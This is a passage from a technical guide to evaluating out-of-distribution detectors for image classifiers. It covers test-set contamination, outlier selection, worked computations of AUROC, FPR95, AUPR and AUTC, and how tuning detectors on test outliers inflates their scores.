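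Outliers drawn from ImageNet-21k may not be novel to many newer networks, which train on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet-1k. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) warn in *ICONIC-444* that this could inflate scores. The 13 networks in the table avoid this problem because they were trained only on ImageNet-1k. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for the effect in NINCO and found no special gain on classes that overlapped with ImageNet-21k, but evaluators should still check which data a network was trained on.

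### Errors in the in-distribution data

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* takes its outliers from ImageNet-1k's own 50,000 validation images, which usually serve as the ID half of the test, whereas the sets described so far start from images outside ImageNet-1k. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 and assigned none of the thousand classes to 2,597 of them. Two annotators independently examined each of these, using a language model's description, a reverse image search, the original label and lists of similar ID classes. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed. They accepted an image as an outlier only if they could name what it showed. For example, one image labelled "electric ray" showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish.

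Of the 2,597 images, 655 were outliers, 962 contained an in-distribution object, and 980 remained ambiguous. One round of expert judgement was not enough, since even among the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had placed outside the thousand classes, 197 contained an in-distribution object.

These outliers went through the same collection process as the ID images, so a detector cannot identify them by differences in collection. They are also hard to detect because ImageNet's original labellers mistook each one for an ID class. The lowest miss rate with EVA02-L was 65.0 percent, compared with 16.9 percent on NINCO and 18.8 percent on ImageNet-OOD. With 655 images, the sampling error is below 3.9 points either way, which is too small to explain the gap.

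The lowest miss rate of any system, 51.2 percent, came from a vision-language model, a network that compares images with written names. The researchers gave it the thousand ID names, general dictionary words, and, for each ID class, the names of about 20 close relatives suggested by a language model. When they gave it the correct names of the 655 outliers instead, its miss rate fell to 6.0 percent. A system in real use could not have that list, but the result suggests that the model could tell these objects apart and mainly lacked their names.

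The 655 images also affect every older test that used the full validation set as ID data. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a detector flags 2,500 of the 50,000 images. A perfect detector would flag all 655 outliers, so about a quarter of the flags counted as false alarms would be correct, and its actual false-alarm rate would be 3.7 percent. The effect on real detectors is smaller because they miss most of these images.

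Similar errors occur in object detection, the task of drawing a box around each object in a picture and naming it. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found that up to 13 percent of the objects in the OOD test sets of widely used benchmarks belong to ID classes. They also found the reverse error. If a picture that should contain only unknown objects also contains a known one, a network that boxes and names it correctly is marked wrong. By the formula above, 13 percent contamination would make a perfect detector appear to miss about 12 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that these faults contribute to the high error rates reported in earlier papers.

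### Outliers of graded difficulty

ICONIC-444 avoids contamination by controlling how the images are made. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger photographed 444 kinds of small object, 387 of them foods, as the objects fell through a prototype of an industrial sorting machine. They ran one class at a time, cleaned the machine between runs and photographed each object only once. They also used classifiers to find suspicious images and checked those by hand. The dataset has more than 3.1 million images.

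In each of four tasks, the classifier learns some of the foods, such as 12 varieties of wheat or 29 kinds of seed and kernel. The outliers come in four groups. Near outliers are other foods, and far outliers are materials such as glass and stones. Extreme outliers are pictures from ImageNet and three other public collections. Synthetic outliers are images that imitate faults such as a broken camera. The table gives miss rates at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, averaged over the four tasks and two networks, for four of the 22 detectors. GRAM, the best of them, detects unusual patterns in the network's intermediate layers.

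| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 32.4% | 15.9% | 14.1% |
| Softmax baseline | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 62.4% |
| ASH-B | 86.5% | 80.5% | 82.3% | 81.8% |

The near and far objects fell past the same camera, in front of the same blue background, as the ID objects, so differences in style contribute little to the scores in those two columns. The extreme outliers lack that control, so GRAM's perfect score on them is not evidence of how well it would perform on a sorting line.

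ASH-B, the best detector in Yang and colleagues' test on OpenImage-O, came second to last in Krumpl and colleagues' test. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that uniform pictures of single objects favour detectors that use the network's internal features, while the varied scenes of ImageNet favour methods like ASH-B, which adjust the network's activations. A food company that relied on ImageNet results could therefore choose a poor detector. The company might also want a lower false-alarm rate, because Krumpl and colleagues regard throwing away 5 percent of good product as typically unacceptable. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, GRAM's miss rate on near outliers rises to 54.6 percent.

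The softmax baseline's 57.2 percent on extreme outliers shows that some detectors fail even on easy cases. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same with 17 kinds of synthetic image, which they call unit tests. On a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1k, the Mahalanobis detector missed every all-black, all-white and all-grey image, while the softmax baseline caught them all. A blocked lens or a dead camera could produce such images. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend counting a test as failed if the miss rate exceeds 10 percent, and leaving these tests out of the averages so that easy outliers cannot inflate the overall score.

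### Splitting classes by meaning

Recalcati and colleagues had in mind a scene classifier, trained on Places365, that automatically tags pictures from social media. The usual protocol would treat every ImageNet class without an exact match in Places365 as OOD. But a picture of a bed probably shows a bedroom, and a user would accept "mountain" as a tag for a picture that ImageNet labels "alp", so flagging these images as OOD would help no one.

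They therefore sorted the ImageNet classes by meaning, in two ways. An automatic method measured how close each class name was to the Places365 names in WordNet and moved 56 to 140 of the thousand classes to the ID side, depending on the cut-off. In a manual version, they moved 356 classes that either appear in Places365 or show objects typical of one of its scenes, and also included pictures from SUN397, another scene collection.

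The ranking of the detectors changed with the choice of outliers. When the outliers were house numbers, OODL, which draws a boundary around the ID features from one layer of the network, had the highest AUROC at 99.8 percent, with Max-Logit at 99.0. OODL led by 1.5 points when all the unmatched ImageNet classes were outliers, and by 3.3 points on the automatic split that moved 140 classes. On the manual split, Max-Logit overtook OODL and had the highest AUROC, at 75.9 percent. The softmax baseline trailed Max-Logit on every version of the test.

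This result needs some caution because Recalcati and colleagues suspect that their manual labels favour methods based on the classifier's outputs. The classifier tended to tag dogs as "veterinarian's office" or "kennel" whatever the background. If the labels count such an animal class as ID, a detector gets credit for accepting an image that the classifier has confidently mislabelled. Rankings also often differ between dataset pairs for other reasons. Even so, the experiment shows that sorting classes into ID and OOD is a decision about the intended use, and that it can determine which detector appears best.

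### A clean test set is still a selection

Careful cleaning removes wrong labels, but researchers still have to choose which outliers to include. Bitterwolf and colleagues say their 64 classes are not a random sample, because nobody can sample at random from everything a system might encounter. They aimed for variety and difficulty instead. Yang and colleagues likewise do not guarantee that results on ImageNet-OOD hold for safety-critical applications.

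The choice of outlier set strongly affects the measured miss rate. Even among hand-cleaned sets, the lowest miss rate with EVA02-L ranged from 12.2 percent, on what remained of eleven older sets after cleaning, to 65.0 percent on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Neither figure is a detector's general miss rate, and an average over the sets would describe a mixture of outliers that no system encounters in use.

The mixture matters within a single test set too. In ICONIC-444's almond task, GRAM missed 31.6 percent of one type of glass shard and 90.6 percent of wood pellets. If the foreign matter on a production line is half these shards and half pellets, the miss rate is about 61 percent. With nine-tenths shards and one-tenth pellets, it is about 38 percent. An operator who knows the likely mixture can calculate this rate, but only if the evaluator has published a result for each class.

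The best outliers for testing come from the system's own setting, such as logged inputs that staff rejected, past equipment faults, and objects that could plausibly appear in front of the camera. Public datasets can fill gaps. Even a good collection covers only novelty that someone foresaw or has already seen, and still images leave out the unfamiliar situations that a system that takes actions reaches through its own decisions.

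### A checklist for accepting a test set

1. Before looking at any dataset, list the kinds of novel input expected in use. Check that the test set contains examples of each kind, and write down which kinds are missing.
2. Compare the outlier classes with the ID classes by meaning, including broader and narrower terms. Matching names exactly will not catch "hayfield" and "hay".
3. Inspect at least 400 random outlier images for ID objects, including the background. If 5 percent turn out to be contaminated, a sample of 400 fixes that share to within about 2 points. Multiply the share by 0.95 to get the miss rate that a perfect detector would appear to have, and clean the set if the result is large compared with the differences between detectors.
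4. Inspect the ID test images for outliers in the same way.
5. Have two people judge each doubtful image independently. Leave out the images on which they cannot agree, and report how many there were.
6. Compare how the two sets were collected, including cameras, websites, image sizes and file formats. Run the detectors on an untrained copy of the network, and look for a difference in style if the AUROC is far from 0.5.
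7. Add images of known classes in an altered style, such as a different camera or lighting. A detector that flags these as often as the new classes is probably reacting to style.
8. Find out whether the network has already trained on the outlier classes.
9. Include near outliers that a person could confuse with an ID class. Keep black frames, noise and other easy cases as separate pass-or-fail tests.
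10. Count the images in each class. With 100 images, a miss rate can be off by as much as 10 points in either direction.
11. Publish the miss rate for each outlier class, so that readers can weight the classes by what they expect to meet.

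## Computing AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95 percent true-positive rate

An evaluator runs the detector on the labeled test data and gets two lists of novelty scores, one for the ID inputs and one for the OOD inputs. AUROC and FPR95 each reduce the two lists to a single number. Both are easy to compute by hand on a small example, which also shows what each number leaves out.

### A ROC curve from ten scores

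Suppose a detector gives five ID images the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.70, and five OOD images the scores 0.30, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate, which is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold.

The curve starts with the threshold above every score, where the detector flags nothing. The threshold then drops past one score at a time. Each OOD score it passes adds 1/5 to the detection rate, and each ID score adds 1/5 to the false-alarm rate.

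| Threshold lowered to | Image now flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | OOD | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.80 | OOD | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.70 | ID | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | OOD | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | OOD | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.35 | ID | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.30 | OOD | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | ID | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.10 | ID | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | ID | 1 | 1 |

On a graph, the curve goes up with each OOD image and to the right with each ID image. The area under it consists of five strips, one for each ID image. Every strip is 0.2 wide, and the heights are 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1:

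AUROC = 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.84

Counting pairs gives the same answer. Five OOD images and five ID images make 25 pairs. The OOD image with score 0.30 outranks three ID images, the OOD images with scores 0.55 and 0.60 outrank four each, and the OOD images with scores 0.80 and 0.90 outrank all five. That makes 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21 correctly ordered pairs, and 21/25 = 0.84.

The two methods must agree, because the height of each strip is the share of OOD images that score above one particular ID image. Averaging those shares over the ID images gives the share of all pairs in the right order. In general, for n ID scores s and m OOD scores o:

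AUROC = (number of pairs with o > s + ½ × number of pairs with o = s) / (n × m)

If the ID image at 0.70 had instead scored 0.60, the same as an OOD image, that pair would count as half and the AUROC would be 21.5/25 = 0.86. On the graph, the two images would cross the threshold together and produce a diagonal step with half a rectangle under it.

For large test sets, it is quicker to rank all the scores together from lowest to highest, add up the ranks of the OOD images, and subtract m(m + 1)/2. In the example, the OOD images have ranks 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 36, and 36 − 15 = 21. CIFAR-10 against SVHN has about 260 million pairs, and sorting the scores avoids comparing each pair.

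### Why nearly every paper reports AUROC

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no paper on OOD detection that left out AUROC. One advantage of AUROC is that the evaluator does not have to choose a threshold, which helps when nobody yet knows where the detector will run or how much harm a false alarm will do there. Another is that AUROC does not depend on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs in the test. If each of the five ID scores appeared ten times, 210 of the 250 pairs would be in the right order, and the AUROC would still be 0.84.

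AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores are positive, doubling them, squaring them or taking their logarithms leaves it unchanged, so an evaluator can compare a detector that outputs a probability with one that outputs an unbounded distance. Swapping which class counts as positive also leaves AUROC unchanged, provided that the direction of the score is reversed too. Lu and colleagues define AUROC as the chance that an ID input scores higher than an OOD input, which is correct for a score that measures familiarity. Applying that definition to a novelty score would turn 0.84 into 0.16, so a value far below 0.5 is a reason to check for a sign error before concluding that the detector is poor.

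Paplhám and colleagues point out that their ideal OOD score, the density ratio, gets the best possible AUROC and FPR95, because both metrics depend on a score only through its ROC curve. The ROC curves of two real detectors often cross, however, so each detector is better over part of the range. AUROC averages the true-positive rate over all false-alarm rates, including those that no user would accept. In the ten-score example, the false-alarm rates between 40 and 100 percent contribute 0.60 of the 0.84.

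### Two error rates called FPR95

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at a single point on the ROC curve, and the choice of positive class determines which point. Let F(λ) be the false-alarm rate at threshold λ and M(λ) the miss rate.

- With ID as the positive class, the evaluator sets λ so that F(λ) = 0.05, and FPR95 = M(λ), the miss rate at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.
- With OOD as the positive class, the evaluator sets λ so that M(λ) = 0.05, and FPR95 = F(λ), the false-alarm rate at a 5 percent miss rate.

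In the example with ten scores, each class has only five images, so a true-positive rate of at least 95 percent requires all five to be classified correctly. With ID as positive, the threshold must be above 0.70 to let every ID image pass. The detector then misses the OOD images at 0.30, 0.55 and 0.60, so FPR95 is 60 percent. With OOD as positive, the threshold must drop to 0.30, which also flags the ID images at 0.35 and 0.70, so FPR95 is 40 percent.

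The gap can be much wider. Suppose that ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so that Φ(1.645) = 0.95. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score has mean 3 and variance 1² + 2² = 5, and AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

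AUROC = Φ(3/√5) = Φ(1.342) ≈ 0.91

If ID is the positive class, the FPR95 threshold is 1.645, which 5 percent of ID scores exceed. The share of OOD scores below it is Φ((1.645 − 3)/2) = Φ(−0.678), or about 25 percent. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold is 3 − 1.645 × 2 = −0.29, which 5 percent of OOD scores fall below. The share of ID scores above it is 1 − Φ(−0.29), or about 61 percent. Two papers could therefore correctly report FPR95 values of 25 percent and 61 percent for the same detector on the same data.

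Two definitions of FPR95 are in current use. Lu and colleagues describe it as "the proportion of OOD samples erroneously identified as ID", which is a miss rate, although they also call it a guide to the model's tendency to raise false alarms. Liang and colleagues used the miss-rate definition for ODIN in 2017. *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026), a paper on detecting outlier nodes in graphs, describes FPR95 as "the rate at which ID samples are misclassified as OOD", which is a false-alarm rate. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) gives the formulas for true and false positives but doesn't name the positive class, so readers have to guess it from the earlier papers it follows.

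Researchers also disagree about which class earlier work counted as positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive in version 1.5 of the OpenOOD benchmark and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper as precedent. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list both that paper and the first version of OpenOOD as counting ID as positive. If they are right, the meaning of FPR95 changed between the two versions of OpenOOD, and the FPR95 figures from one are not comparable with those from the other.

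Papers also disagree over whether FPR95 is a threshold-free metric. Wang and colleagues call it independent of the threshold, while Zhang and colleagues say it reflects performance at one specific threshold. Zhang and colleagues' description is more accurate, because FPR95 describes the detector at only one setting, even though the evaluator doesn't choose that setting by judgement.

The simplest remedy is to replace the abbreviation with a descriptive table heading, such as "miss rate at 5 percent false alarms", which takes slightly more space but is unambiguous. Reporting both error rates is better still, because either one alone can make a detector look better than it is.

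### What an AUROC usually implies about FPR95

If the ID and OOD scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, AUROC determines FPR95. Let the ID scores have mean 0 and the OOD scores mean d, both with standard deviation 1. Then:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − d)

The two definitions of FPR95 agree here because the distributions are mirror images. An AUROC of 0.99 requires d = 3.29, which is twice 1.645, so FPR95 is Φ(−1.645), or 5 percent. An AUROC of 0.95 requires d = 2.33, so FPR95 is Φ(−0.68), or about 25 percent.

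| AUROC | FPR95 with equal spreads |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5.0% |
| 0.995 | 2.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.3% |

Under these assumptions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 still misses a quarter of the outliers when it wrongly flags one familiar input in twenty. Small gains near the top of the scale can matter because, in the table, going from 0.99 to 0.995 more than halves the share of outliers missed.

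Real scores only sometimes fit this pattern. In Liang and colleagues' test on Tiny ImageNet crops, the formula predicts an FPR95 of 4.5 percent from ODIN's AUROC of 99.1 percent, close to the measured 4.3. For the softmax baseline, with an AUROC of 95.3 percent, it predicts 23 percent, well below the measured 34.7. The formula is useful as a reference point because a measured FPR95 well above the prediction usually means that a minority of ID images have very high novelty scores, which forces the threshold up.

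At an AUROC of 0.5, the formula gives an FPR95 of 95 percent. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of about 50 percent for ODIN on three graph datasets, but an FPR95 of 100 percent on all three. A likely explanation is that nearly all the scores were tied. No threshold can then accept 95 percent of one class without accepting everything in the other, while AUROC stays near 50 percent because it counts each tie as half. Rounding in the software could produce this combination, so the raw scores are worth checking when it appears.

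### Equal AUROC, different error rates

The example with standard deviations of 1 and 2 has an AUROC of 0.91. We call it the wide detector because its OOD scores are widely spread. A second detector, which we call the narrow detector, has the same AUROC, but its in-distribution and OOD scores both have a standard deviation of 1, and its OOD scores have a mean of 1.90. The table gives the miss rates of both detectors at several false-alarm rates.

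| False-alarm rate | Wide detector misses | Narrow detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52% | 88% |
| 1% | 37% | 67% |
| 5% | 25% | 40% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% |
| 50% | 7% | 3% |

The two detectors have the same AUROC, but the wide one is better for an operator who can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand, because it catches about four times as many outliers at that rate. The narrow one is better when the operator has to catch nearly every outlier and can tolerate many false alarms.

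FPR95 does separate the wide and narrow detectors, but which one scores better depends on which class is treated as positive. With ID as positive, the wide detector has an FPR95 of 25 percent and the narrow one 40 percent. With OOD as positive, the wide detector's FPR95 rises to 61 percent, while the narrow one's stays at 40 percent.

A more extreme case appears in Liang and colleagues' tests of the softmax baseline on a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-100. For crops from Tiny ImageNet, the baseline had an AUROC of 83.0 percent and missed 67.8 percent of the outliers at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. For images of uniform random noise, the AUROC was almost the same, 83.2 percent, but the miss rate was 88.3 percent. With a different network and Gaussian noise, the baseline had an AUROC of 84.3 percent but missed 99.2 percent of the images.

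Such a combination is possible if the noise images all have nearly the same score. Suppose this score is higher than the scores of 84 percent of the ID images and lower than those of the other 16 percent. The AUROC is then 0.84. Every noise image falls below any threshold strict enough to keep false alarms at 5 percent, so the detector catches none of them. The ROC curve runs along the bottom of the graph until the false-alarm rate reaches 16 percent, then jumps to the top.

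### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC restricts the area to the false-alarm rates that matter to the user. If D(f) is the detection rate at false-alarm rate f, then up to a limit α:

partial AUROC = ∫ D(f) df, for f from 0 to α

Dividing the area by α gives the average detection rate over the allowed range, which is easier to interpret. In the ten-score example with α = 0.2, only the first strip counts. Its area is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and dividing by 0.2 gives 0.40. So the detector catches only 40 percent of the outliers at the false-alarm rates the user would accept, even though its AUROC is 0.84.

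With α = 0.05, the average detection rate is about 0.68 for the wide detector and 0.44 for the narrow one, a difference that their AUROCs did not show.

Partial AUROC comes in several versions. The areas before division are about 0.034 and 0.022. Another common version rescales the area so that a random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1:

rescaled partial AUROC = ½ × (1 + (area − α²/2)/(α − α²/2))

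This gives the wide detector about 0.83 and the narrow one about 0.71. Values from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same limit and version. A value of 0.71 on the rescaled version can look good even though the detector misses more than half of the outliers.

A user who worries mainly about misses can apply the same idea to the top of the graph, averaging the false-alarm rate over detection rates between, say, 95 and 100 percent. In either case, the evaluator should fix the limit before seeing the results, because when curves cross, it is easy to find a limit at which a favoured detector wins. A very strict limit also leaves little data. With 10,000 ID test images, the range up to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent depends on the ten highest-scoring images.

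### AUPR and detection error

The area under the precision-recall curve, AUPR, has the same problem with the positive class as FPR95, though many papers avoid confusion by reporting both versions. AUPR-Out counts OOD as positive. Precision is the share of alarms raised by OOD inputs, and recall is the share of OOD inputs flagged. AUPR-In counts ID as positive, so precision is the share of passed inputs that are ID, and recall is the share of ID inputs that pass. For either version, with P and R as the precision and recall after each input in the ranking:

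AUPR = Σ (R_k − R_(k−1)) × P_k

The sum has a term only where the ranking reaches a positive input, so it equals the average of the precisions at those points. With the ten images ranked from most to least novel, the precisions at the five OOD images are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7, so AUPR-Out is 0.853. With the images ranked from least to most novel, the precisions at the five ID images are 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/8, so AUPR-In is 0.885.

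Software that joins the points of the curve with straight lines gives an AUPR-Out of 0.835 instead of 0.853. The difference shrinks as the test set grows, but it can matter for small outlier sets.

AUPR-Out gives most weight to the inputs ranked most novel, which trigger the first alarms, so it is sensitive to ID images with very high novelty scores. Tiny ImageNet crops and uniform noise had similar AUROCs of about 83 percent, but Liang and colleagues measured an AUPR-Out of 80.8 percent for the crops and 73.1 percent for the noise. AUPR-In was higher for the noise, at 88.1 percent compared with 85.3 percent for the crops. Reporting only AUPR-In would make the noise look easier to detect, although its miss rate was 20 points higher. Unlike AUROC, both AUPR measures depend on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs, so their values are not comparable between test sets with different ratios.

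Lu and colleagues define AUPR with ID as positive, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive throughout. A column headed just "AUPR" is therefore ambiguous.

Detection error, another number in many older tables, also has two definitions. Liang and colleagues average the two error rates at the threshold where 95 percent of ID inputs pass:

detection error = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × miss rate

By this definition even a perfect detector has an error of 2.5 percent, which is the value reported for ODIN on noise images, all of which it detected. DeVries and Taylor instead take the lowest average of the two error rates over all thresholds, which is zero for a perfect detector. The two definitions give 15.0 and 14.6 percent for the wide detector, so the difference matters mainly for very good detectors. Both definitions weight ID and OOD inputs equally, whatever their real frequencies.

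### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that AUROC ignores how far apart the scores are. To illustrate this, they simulated the scores of nine imaginary detectors in three groups, where detectors in the same group had nearly identical AUROC.

In the first group, no ID score overlapped with any OOD score, so all three detectors were perfect by the usual metrics. But one had a wide gap between the two sets of scores and another had almost none. A small threshold error would be harmless for the detector with the wide gap but could ruin the other. In the second group, where AUROC was above 95 percent, one detector gave ID and OOD inputs such similar scores that a slightly low threshold would flag many ID inputs and a slightly high one would miss many outliers. Of the standard metrics, only the miss rate at a 5 percent false-alarm rate penalised it.

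The three detectors in the last group had an AUROC of almost 85 percent. One spread its ID scores evenly over the whole range, leaving no obvious place for a threshold, but of the three it had the best AUPR-Out and the lowest miss rate at 5 percent false alarms. The other two had a sensible threshold at about 0.4.

Their proposed remedy is the area under the threshold curve, AUTC. It requires scores between 0 and 1. The evaluator plots the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold, measures the area under each curve, and takes the average:

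AUTC = (area under false-alarm curve + area under miss curve) / 2

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that gives every ID input 0 and every OOD input 1 has an AUTC of 0, one with no separation has 0.5, and one that reverses these scores has 1. The choice of positive class and the sizes of the two test sets do not affect the result. Among the nine simulated detectors, the one with the wide gap and a well-separated one from the second group had clearly better AUTCs than the rest. The detector with similar ID and OOD scores had the worst AUTC, despite its AUROC of more than 95 percent.

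There is a simpler way to compute it. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the false-alarm curve is the mean ID score, and the area under the miss curve is one minus the mean OOD score. Therefore:

AUTC = ½ × (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score)

In the ten-score example the means are 0.28 and 0.63, so AUTC is ½ × (1 + 0.28 − 0.63) = 0.325. AUTC depends only on the difference between the two means, so it doesn't measure how much the scores overlap around the threshold, where the errors occur.

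Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, a network whose output layer approximates a Gaussian process (a statistical model of uncertainty). The training data was CIFAR-10, and the outliers came from Tiny ImageNet.

| | ODIN | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 99.11% | 97.38% |
| Area under false-alarm curve | 45.17% | 2.85% |
| Area under miss curve | 21.97% | 49.98% |
| AUTC | 33.57% | 26.42% |
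| Miss rate at 5% false alarms | 4.30% | 14.11% |

SNGP has the better AUTC because its ID scores are concentrated near 0, whereas ODIN's ID scores average 0.45. But ODIN ranks the inputs better and, at the same false-alarm rate, misses less than a third as many outliers. On the other two outlier sets, LSUN and SVHN, SNGP is better by both AUROC and AUTC.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues support AUTC by reporting that moving the threshold changed miss rates more on outlier sets with a higher AUTC. ODIN's miss rate on SVHN fell from 50.92 to 17.00 percent when its false-alarm rate rose from 5 to about 20 percent. This is weak support, since a detector that misses half of the outliers has more room to improve than one that misses 4 percent. The paper leaves open whether wider separation makes a detector more robust to new outliers.

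The most serious weakness, which they acknowledge, is that AUTC changes when someone rescales the scores. Halving all ten scores in the example raises AUTC from 0.325 to 0.41, even though the detector flags the same images if the threshold is halved too. A steep S-shaped function centred on 0.5 would push the scores towards 0 and 1 without changing their order, and AUTC would fall to about 0.20. The AUROC is 0.84 in all three cases. A researcher could therefore improve a detector's AUTC without improving its ability to find outliers.

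The problem is hard to avoid because many detectors, including those based on distances, have no upper limit on their scores, so the evaluator has to choose a way to rescale them to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the evaluator adds to the example a sixth OOD image with a score of 9 and divides all the scores by 9. The detector ranks the new image correctly, and AUROC rises to 26/30, or 0.87. But the other scores are now bunched near 0, and AUTC gets worse, from 0.325 to 0.40.

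AUTC also conflicts with calibration. A user may want a score of 0.7 to mean a 70 percent chance that the input is novel, but AUTC penalises such intermediate scores. It also weights false alarms and misses equally, so Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting the two areas separately or weighting them by how serious each error is. They also recommend reporting AUTC alongside the error rates at a fixed threshold. Because AUTC depends on the scale of the scores, it is best used to compare detectors whose scores already have the same meaning, such as two estimates of the probability that an input is novel. For other comparisons, a plot of both error rates against the threshold is more useful than the area, because it shows how far the threshold can move before either error rate becomes unacceptable.

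## Tuning a detector without learning from the test outliers

Most detectors have settings that someone must choose before the detector is scored. ODIN has a temperature and a perturbation size, the amount by which it changes each pixel. ReAct, another post-hoc detector, needs a clipping level, above which it cuts off the classifier's activations. Detectors that combine several layers of a network need a weight for each layer. Researchers usually try many values and keep those that best separate some ID inputs from a set of outliers, called the tuning outliers. If the tuning outliers come from the same source as the test outliers, information about the test leaks into the settings, and the score overstates how well the detector would do on unforeseen outliers.

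### How the leak happens

ODIN is the best-known case. Liang and colleagues followed these steps for each pair of ID and outlier datasets:

1. Set aside 1,000 random images from the outlier dataset.
2. Try ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.004, which makes 210 combinations.
3. Keep the combination with the lowest miss rate on the 1,000 images at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.
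4. Report the results on the remaining images of the same outlier dataset.

If a researcher skips Step 1 and picks the best combination on the test images themselves, the reported miss rate tends to be too low. Suppose all 210 combinations have a true miss rate of 30 percent and the test contains 100 outliers. Chance alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the lowest of 210 independent measurements would be about 18 percent. With 1,000 outliers, it would be about 26 percent. The effect is usually smaller because real combinations make many of the same mistakes, but it still favours detectors with more combinations to try.

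Holding out images does not prevent a detector's settings from fitting one particular dataset. For example, a detector might have two possible settings, and a researcher might test it on two outlier datasets.

| | Photographs missed | House numbers missed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Setting B | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Best setting for each dataset | 5% | 15% | 10% |

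A researcher who tunes separately for each dataset reports the last row. An operator has to install either A or B without knowing which kind of outlier will arrive, so the best available average is 20 percent.

Teney and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that this kind of overfitting is worse than in ordinary machine learning. Settings that suit the training data usually suit test data from the same source, but the best settings for test data from a different source may be far from those, so choosing on the test data brings a larger gain. They studied a benchmark for answering questions about pictures, whose designers made the common training answers rare in the test. It has no validation set, and almost all the methods they reviewed used the test set to choose between models. Simple baselines that exploited the known design, including one that answered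 at random, beat the best published results on some types of question. Although the task is different, tuning an outlier detector on the test outliers is the same mistake.

### Four grades of leak

The more closely the tuning outliers resemble the test outliers, the less we can learn from the score about how the detector performs on unforeseen inputs. The examples in the table are for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

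| Tuning outliers | Example | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The test images | Tune and test on the same house numbers | Nothing reliable, since it includes luck |
| Other images from the same dataset | Tune on 1,000 house numbers, test on the other 25,032 | Detection of a kind of outlier known in advance |
| The same kind of dataset | Tune on 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, test on its other classes | Detection of new objects in a familiar style |
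| Unrelated data | Tune on Tiny ImageNet, test on house numbers | Detection of an unforeseen kind of outlier |

The third grade is easy to overlook because the tuning and test outliers have different names or classes. Liang and colleagues wrote that the choice of tuning outliers for ODIN "appears to be unimportant", possibly because their photographic outlier sets were much alike. They cropped or shrank pictures from both Tiny ImageNet and the scene collection LSUN to 32 by 32 pixels. Zhang and colleagues later excluded the shrunken versions of both from OpenOOD because obvious processing artefacts made them trivial to detect. Settings that pick up such artefacts in one dataset would also work on the other.

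### OD-test

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) was an early attempt to measure the damage from tuning on the test outliers. Its procedure, OD-test, adds a third dataset to the usual pair of in-distribution and outlier datasets.

1. Split the ID dataset into training, validation and test parts. For CIFAR-10, these have 40,000, 10,000 and 10,000 images.
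2. Fit everything that needs only ID data, such as the classifier, on the training part.
3. Pick one outlier dataset for tuning, and choose the detector's free settings, including its threshold, to separate that dataset from the ID validation part.
4. Freeze the detector and measure how accurately it separates the ID test part from a different outlier dataset. Repeat this for every remaining outlier dataset.
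5. Return to step 3 with another tuning dataset until each has had a turn, and average all the accuracies.

Shafaei and colleagues gave ID inputs and outliers equal weight, so random guessing scores 50 percent. Each of six image datasets served as the ID data in turn: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10, which has larger photographs. A collection of letters and two kinds of random noise served only as outliers.

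This gives each ID dataset up to eight outlier sets. Shafaei and colleagues left out incompatible combinations, and judging by their counts, four ID datasets kept all eight outlier sets and two kept seven. The excluded pair is probably CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share most of their classes. The conventional test then has 4 × 8 + 2 × 7 = 46 pairs. OD-test adds a third dataset to each pair, taken from the remaining outlier sets, which makes 4 × 8 × 7 + 2 × 7 × 6 = 308 triplets. Running every detector on all of them took more than 10,000 experiments.

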